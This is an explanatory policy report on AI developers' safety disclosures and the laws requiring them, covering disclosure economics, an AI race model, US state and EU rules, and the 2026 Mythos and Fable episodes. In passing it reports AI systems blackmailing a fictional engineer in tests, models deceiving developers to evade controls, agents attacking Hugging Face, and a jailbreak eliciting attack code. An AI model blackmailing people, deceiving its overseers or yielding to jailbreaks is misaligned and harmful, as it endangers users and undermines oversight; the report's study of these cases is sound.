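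They concluded that either system could be better for society. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers all the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to gather more. But in their model, the extra tests under voluntary disclosure help consumers only by producing more good news, because firms still hide bad results. The objection is therefore much weaker if a government wants to learn about dangers. If compulsory disclosure reduces testing by a third, officials still see every bad result from the remaining tests, whereas under voluntary disclosure they would see none.

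The objection is stronger if companies use bad results to make their products safer. Polinsky and Shavell left this out of their model, in which testing measures a product's risk without changing it. AI developers use test results to fix problems, as Anthropic did with the early snapshots of Opus 4. A developer that skipped such a test to avoid having to report a problem would also lose the chance to fix it.

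Governments can require tests as well as disclosure, and Polinsky and Shavell agreed that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should make firms disclose everything they found. But regulators rarely know enough to specify the right tests. US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A rule written in 2025 that required Anthropic's blackmail test would have gone out of date within months. Anthropic's 2026 proposal avoids this problem by naming dangers instead of tests.

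Golding also found that compulsory testing could raise welfare, by giving firms a reason to improve their products, or lower it, because tests cost money. In his model, firms never test too little and sometimes test too much, because part of a firm's benefit from testing is looking better than its competitors. Polinsky and Shavell expected too little testing under compulsory disclosure, because a firm cannot charge its customers for the full benefit of the information. Too little testing seems more likely for catastrophic AI risks, because most of the people a test might protect are not customers.

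Polinsky and Shavell showed that mandatory and voluntary disclosure would have the same effect if a firm had to compensate every injured customer regardless of fault, because customers would no longer need to know the risk. Such liability would be little help in a catastrophe, which could kill people who never bought the product and cause damages that no company could pay.

Penalties for withholding information can also reduce disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. In this model, raising the damages or the chance of being caught makes the seller disclose less often. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing. Fines paid to a government would not compensate buyers,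 so the result may not apply to transparency laws.

### A warning that is also an advertisement

In all these models, outsiders agree on what counts as bad news, but an AI company's audiences do not. When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, an official could read the news as a warning about cyberattacks, while a bank that wanted to find flaws in its own software could read it as a reason to use the model. A warning that a model could soon help amateurs make biological weapons also implies that the model knows a lot of biology, which may interest a drug company. Such news can also help with fundraising and hiring. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, observes that publishing research helps AI labs attract investment and talented researchers.

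A company might publish warnings about its models' capabilities for the publicity alone. Reports of misbehaviour are better evidence of candour, because no business wants an assistant that might blackmail its executives. They may still serve the company's interests by demonstrating careful testing or supporting a campaign for rules that it would like.

The order in which Anthropic published its blackmail findings also affected how much they hurt the company. The first report covered only its own model, and headlines around the world linked blackmail with Claude. A month later Anthropic tested its competitors' models, so those companies could no longer benefit from having published nothing comparable. The problem began to look industry-wide, which is also a better argument for regulation. Any developer can test models that its competitors sell access to, but not those they keep for internal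 use.

A company that cannot predict how its audiences will react may say nothing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives uncertainty about an audience's preferences as another reason why unravelling fails. This uncertainty could make a developer hesitate to publish even a capability warning, since the same warning might attract customers or provoke a ban.

### What rivals learn from a disclosure

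Competitors also read system cards. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first transformative AI and found that teams could become more reckless when they knew more about each other's progress.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, drawn at random from 0 to some maximum. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

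If every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if its lead is large enough, so it takes almost no precautions when its lead is small and enmity is high.

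With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

- 0% if neither team knows any capability, even its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if both teams know both

Public knowledge adds danger here because the teams can see when the race is close, and the leader then cuts its precautions. When the race is not close, the leader can take full precautions, but it can't take extra ones to make up for the close races. The size of the effect depends on the numbers used. With a maximum capability of 1 instead of 2, the chance of disaster is 67% whether or not each team knows the other's capability, and 50% if neither team knows even its own.

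The model gives reason to worry about capability warnings, because competitors can learn from them how far ahead a company is. Competitors learn much less about that from a report of blackmail. Such a report may even make them more careful, an effect the model cannot capture because its teams already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners. Confidential reports to a government, like those Kolt and colleagues proposed, would inform officials but not rivals or the public.

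Wasil and colleagues argue more broadly for caution about publishing, because openness about research and models can add to the hype around AI and increase the number of groups able to build advanced systems. They imagine 20 major labs all within three months of the leader, where even the careful ones would feel pressure to cut back on safety and each cut would increase the pressure on the rest. Publishing also can't be undone, while a lab that waits can still publish later. They acknowledge that openness helps outside researchers find flaws, and they are mainly concerned with technical findings and the models themselves. A developer can usually report that a model misbehaved without explaining how to build it.

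Competition has affected companies' promises to pause development more clearly than their promises to publish findings. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In 2025 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy told Transformer, a newsletter the foundation funds, that if AI became highly dangerous within a few years, companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, because they would not have time to prepare. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses labs' safety work, added that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security it would need by 2026 if its own forecasts were right.

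Anthropic changed the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leading team in the race model behaves similarly, taking only the precautions that its lead allows. The new policy relies heavily on publishing roadmaps for future safety work and regular reports on risk. Publishing such reports takes staff time and brings some bad press, whereas a pause could make a developer lose its place in the race. An alarming report from Anthropic therefore no longer comes with an unconditional promise to stop if the company's safeguards are inadequate.

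## Have company disclosure practices become law?

Anthropic could drop its unconditional promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it, but laws now require some other practices that used to be voluntary. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their risk tests when they release a model. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled closely on California's, and the European Union (EU) has related rules with much larger fines. The leading companies already published most of what the state laws require, so the main change is that a state can now fine them if they stop.

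### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

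Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by size and cost, although a smaller model could be just as dangerous, and he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* recounts. The group published a draft of the "trust but verify" report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, in March 2025 and the final version in June.

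The report cites tobacco and oil companies, which had evidence of the harm their products did long before the public saw it. The experts emphasized disclosure partly to avoid repeating that with AI. Besides transparency and reports of harmful events, they recommended outside assessment of the risks and legal protection for whistleblowers. They did not endorse any particular bill.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the group reported. At first the bill contained whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. Over the summer he turned it into a transparency bill and presented the change as following the group's recommendations. The Senate passed it 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his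 veto.

The new law has no ban on releasing dangerous models, no shutdown requirement and no compulsory audit. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version" of it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

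- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The state does not set the danger thresholds or approve the ones a company chooses, but the company must comply with its own framework. It can loosen the framework, much as Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, if it publishes the new version and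 a justification within 30 days.

When it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. Developers below the revenue threshold have fewer duties. They must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, as do the fines in New York's and Illinois's laws.

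### New York and Illinois build on California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California's SB 53 was still in progress. The original version of the RAISE Act went further than California's law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

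Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with a text based on SB 53. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to pass amendments, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. They also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing, which narrows the group with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

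Legislators kept some provisions that California lacks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system at the developers' expense, and it can add reporting or publication requirements by regulation, without a new law. Large developers must also file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts before they may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the office has no power to refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

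Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require annual independent audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The bill had broad bipartisan support, passing the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

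Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire a qualified auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and the state, like the public, has a right to see only the redacted copy.

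The Illinois law does not require the auditor to test any models or decide whether they are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. A month before Pritzker signed the law, Anthropic had proposed going much further, with outside evaluation of the models themselves. The audit is still useful because without it, outsiders can see that a company has a framework but can't easily tell whether the company follows it.

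### California's voluntary audits

California approached outside checks differently. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which prepare for an AI auditing industry but do not require companies to be audited. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 directs a state agency to develop, by 2028, a system for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

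The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require any company to hire an auditor. Companies may still want an audit because a court can consider it when hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm, although the audit does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law leaves that work to an existing agency.

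Auditors may struggle to stay independent when their work is so expensive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the attackers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney. SB 813 lets auditors accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but requires the agency to consider whether auditors depend on those companies operationally. The agency will have to decide whether free credits create such a dependence.

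### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this group, whatever the developer's revenue. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

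In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

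Under the safety chapter, a developer must write a framework much like the American ones, covering biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must give the framework to the Commission's AI Office, and normally a detailed report on each model before putting it on the market. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Officials see much more than the public, which gets only summaries, and only when publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks.

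Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. No American state law gives an authority that last power. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

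| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | As in California | As in California | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations; others if the Commission designates them |
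| **What the public sees** | Framework; model report with summaries of risk tests | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report where needed |
| **What only officials see** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | As in California | As in California | Framework and model report in full |
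| **Deadline for incidents** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Outside check** | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Independent evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

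### Which duties are new?

The California Legislature's findings acknowledged that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, but found some companies' reports inconsistent and insufficient. The state laws therefore mostly require documents that developers already published, with added conditions. A smaller number of duties have no real voluntary precedent.

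| Duty | What leading companies already did | What the state laws add |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Most published one | They must comply with it and justify changes |
| Publish a report on each model | Usually, but sometimes late | It must appear no later than the release |
| Report incidents to an authority | Companies chose what to report | Fixed definitions and deadlines |
| Assess risks from internal use | Some published limited information | Regular confidential summaries |
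| Let employees raise concerns | Policies varied | Anonymous internal channels in California and Illinois |
| Undergo a compliance audit | Outsiders tested some models, but did not routinely audit compliance | Annual audits in Illinois |

If SB 53 had been in force in early 2025, its timing rule would have prohibited Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, assuming the model was above the computing threshold. OpenAI also could not have exempted GPT-4.1 by deciding for itself that it wasn't a frontier model, because the law uses the threshold to define one. In the terms of the disclosure models, the law makes silence easier to interpret. It also makes lying riskier, since a large developer can face a penalty for a materially misleading statement about its safety practices, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

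### Did the findings move lawmakers?

These laws passed while companies were publishing alarming findings, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the findings influenced them. In the four months before Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic published the Opus 4 system card, its blackmail study and its proposal for a transparency law, and the expert group released its final report. Any of these might have helped the bill become law. Illinois legislators added the AI provisions to SB 315 in May 2026 and passed the bill within three weeks. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release that same spring, so the timing is consistent with Mythos having made the bill more urgent.

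When SB 813 was signed, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, justified the bill by saying "Just this week we learned" that powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But the Senate had given the bill its final approval on 30 August, ten days before the signing, so that week's news could at most have influenced Newsom's decision to sign it.

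The official reasons for SB 53 draw more on the experts than on the companies. Its findings name the working group and cite its report and testimony at legislative hearings as evidence of advances that could pose catastrophic risks. They do not mention the blackmail study or any system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise traces key elements of the law to the experts' report. McNerney also said SB 813 put one of the group's main recommendations into law.

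Yet the experts had used the companies' evidence. Their final report said that signs of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft, and it pointed to frontier companies' own reports of worrying jumps in capability. The legislature then cited the experts' report as a reason to act. Company findings thus reached the law through people whom Newsom had chosen and whom legislators could trust more than a company asking for regulation. This is probably the best evidence in the American state laws that disclosure influenced lawmakers. The findings supplied part of the justification for SB 53, though the bill might have passed without them.

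The wording of the laws shows that company practice strongly influenced them. SB 53 requires frameworks with thresholds that may have several tiers, as in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and it allows companies to use a system card to comply. The definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. The drafters evidently knew about such tests and did not want their results to trigger an incident report. The list of serious crimes includes extortion, which would cover blackmail, but the findings don't connect it to Anthropic's study.

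New York and Illinois both copied California, so their laws don't independently confirm that company practices have become law. If company practices influenced California's text, they influenced the other two laws through it. New York's findings repeat, almost word for word, California's statement that the major developers already publish frameworks, and all three laws define catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents in the same way.

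Older proposals provide the strongest evidence against the idea that the findings of 2025 produced these laws. In 2024, SB 1047 had already combined published safety protocols, annual audits and 72-hour incident reports. New York and Illinois reused its reporting deadline, which starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Illinois also reused its annual audit.

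The veto and the expert report explain the form of SB 53 much better than the findings do. The veto showed that Newsom would reject strict limits on releasing models, and his own experts then recommended measures he could accept. Others also helped turn ideas into legislation. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a Senate floor analysis, lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In Illinois, Anthropic took part more directly, through lobbying rather than disclosure. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audit and the protection of trade secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns.

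### Why did Utah's bill fail?

Alarming findings and modest demands were not enough to pass a similar law in Utah. HB 286, sponsored by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting children. It would also have protected whistleblowers. Like SB 53, it left companies free to release their models. In February 2026 the White House sent state senate leaders a letter opposing the bill outright, and it died when the session ended in March.

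The letter was part of a wider campaign. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, but a Democratic governor has less reason to fear the White House than a Republican legislature does. The letter is therefore a likely explanation for HB 286's failure, although bills also fail for many ordinary reasons.

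Published findings were not enough to save Utah's transparency bill from determined opposition in Washington. Utah's legislators had access to the same findings as New York's, and an even milder precedent to copy. Utah might have acted differently had its session not ended before Mythos Preview became public. Illinois voted afterwards, and every House Republican who voted was in favour. But California and New York had passed their laws before Mythos, so states did not need such a striking disclosure to act.

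### What US law still lets developers keep to themselves

Congress has not passed a comparable law, so these state laws determine what developers in the United States must disclose. No state requires a specific test, so a large developer need only summarise the assessments its own framework calls for. The states also do not require developers to publish the full results, the test scenarios, or the instructions they gave the model, all of which outsiders would need to repeat an experiment.

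SB 53 would have required only some of what Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4 system card. The law would have required a summary of the company's assessment of biological-weapons risk. It probably would not have required the blackmail results, because blackmailing a fictional engineer in a test is neither a catastrophe nor a real-world incident. Anthropic would have had to publish those results only if it had made the scenario part of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It could also have omitted its admission that it had left a dataset out of training.

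Apollo's warning against deploying the early snapshot could have stayed secret as well. Developers must disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but not what those evaluators concluded. The duty to publish applies to models a company deploys, so it does not cover every version saved during training. A developer could discover serious misbehaviour in an early version, train it away and never mention it. Fixing the problem would be good engineering, but officials would not learn how often such problems arise or how hard they are to fix.

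Companies also don't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, however capable it is. They must send state officials summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state agency to agree to it.

Companies can also keep real incidents private. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or an ordinary loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone, the break-in would fall outside the definition unless the damage was catastrophic or the agent had deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's code calls for companies to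 report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. No state requires an independent party to read the unredacted text until the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. Officials can share them with other parts of government, but the states promise the public only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

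## How did Washington respond when Anthropic withheld a model as too dangerous?

Under the state laws, a developer may release any model as long as it publishes the required documents. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model but declined to release it because it thought the model's hacking ability was too dangerous for general use. Within three months, President Trump signed an order on testing such models, and his Commerce Department issued a directive that led Anthropic to switch off two newer models for all customers.

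The administration had at first opposed this kind of oversight. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its scheme for the Commerce Department to collect red-team results (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Vice President JD Vance told a Paris meeting that year that the future of AI would be won "by building", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

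Washington's relations with Anthropic were especially bad. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop its limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When it refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities within a few weeks, nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three that the software's maintainers had already repaired:

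- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem
- several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine

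For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once the company releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. A developer can use this method to make a claim that outsiders can check later, without giving attackers a list of targets.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. It called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in free use. The company expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models soon. It hoped to sell such models itself once it had better safeguards.

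The company also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that a misconfigured publishing system had already leaked a blog post about the model's risks.

### From alarm to a cancelled signing

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest US banks to discuss the model, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting as saying the two officials wanted to make sure the banks were defending their systems against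 Mythos and similar models.

Vance also held a call in April with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. He was "alarmed" that such models could enable cyberattacks that local governments were unprepared for, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gokmen (2026). The White House put National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in charge of the response. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei, and both sides called the meeting productive.

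Officials also asked Anthropic to pause wider access to Mythos for operators of critical digital infrastructure. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, as Lee (2026) notes in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*. The administration had promised to remove barriers to AI, but it was now keeping the model from organisations that wanted to use it for defence.

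On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. This helps testers find out what a model can do if someone gets past its protections. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI already had testing agreements, which the government announced in August 2024 and later renegotiated.

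The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order under which developers could choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before trusted partners received it. The draft contained no penalties and ruled out licensing. The White House invited AI executives to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it. Lee reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had relayed the industry's objections by phone in the hours before the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied against the draft. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

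### What the order of 2 June requires

Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order, with the period of government access cut from 90 days to 30. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) instructs federal agencies but imposes no duties on AI companies.

| Task | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending military and national security systems | Defence and national security officials | 2 July |
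| Issue directives on protecting civilian agencies, and help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, with companies that volunteer | Treasury, consulting the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | 2 July |
| Create a classified test of hacking ability and a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
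| Design a voluntary framework for sharing those models with the government | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

A developer that joins the framework can ask whether a model under development crosses the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access to the model before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no minimum wait between the partners' access and a public release. It also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence, approval or permit for a new model.

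The framework gives the public very little information. The test is classified, agencies share its results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the government's access to models comes with confidentiality terms. So although the policy followed a very public warning, it may produce findings that only officials and companies see.

Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that officials could use open-ended orders like this one to extend their control over AI. He called the framework's voluntary character a fiction.

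### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model of the same class in two forms. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public, relying on its strongest safeguards yet to contain the model. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

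Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. No government had previously caused the suspension of general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

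Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

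Anthropic objected to the directive's reasoning and procedure. It said that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had reason to play down the finding. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as Amodei had urged two days before the directive, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

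The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required interagency and public notice process.

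The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government early access to future models with stronger capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

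According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what Anthropic had done about access by foreign nationals, which the directive was formally about. The known changes concerned safeguards and testing, so the department may have used export law simply because it was the quickest way to stop a release.

### What moved the administration?

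Bessent and Powell met the bankers on the day of the public announcement. The speed of this response suggests that Mythos caused it, but the announcement itself may not have prompted it. Many of the bankers were already in Washington, so officials could have arranged the meeting at short notice. But Anthropic had been discussing the model with officials, and some of them had probably heard the warning before the public did.

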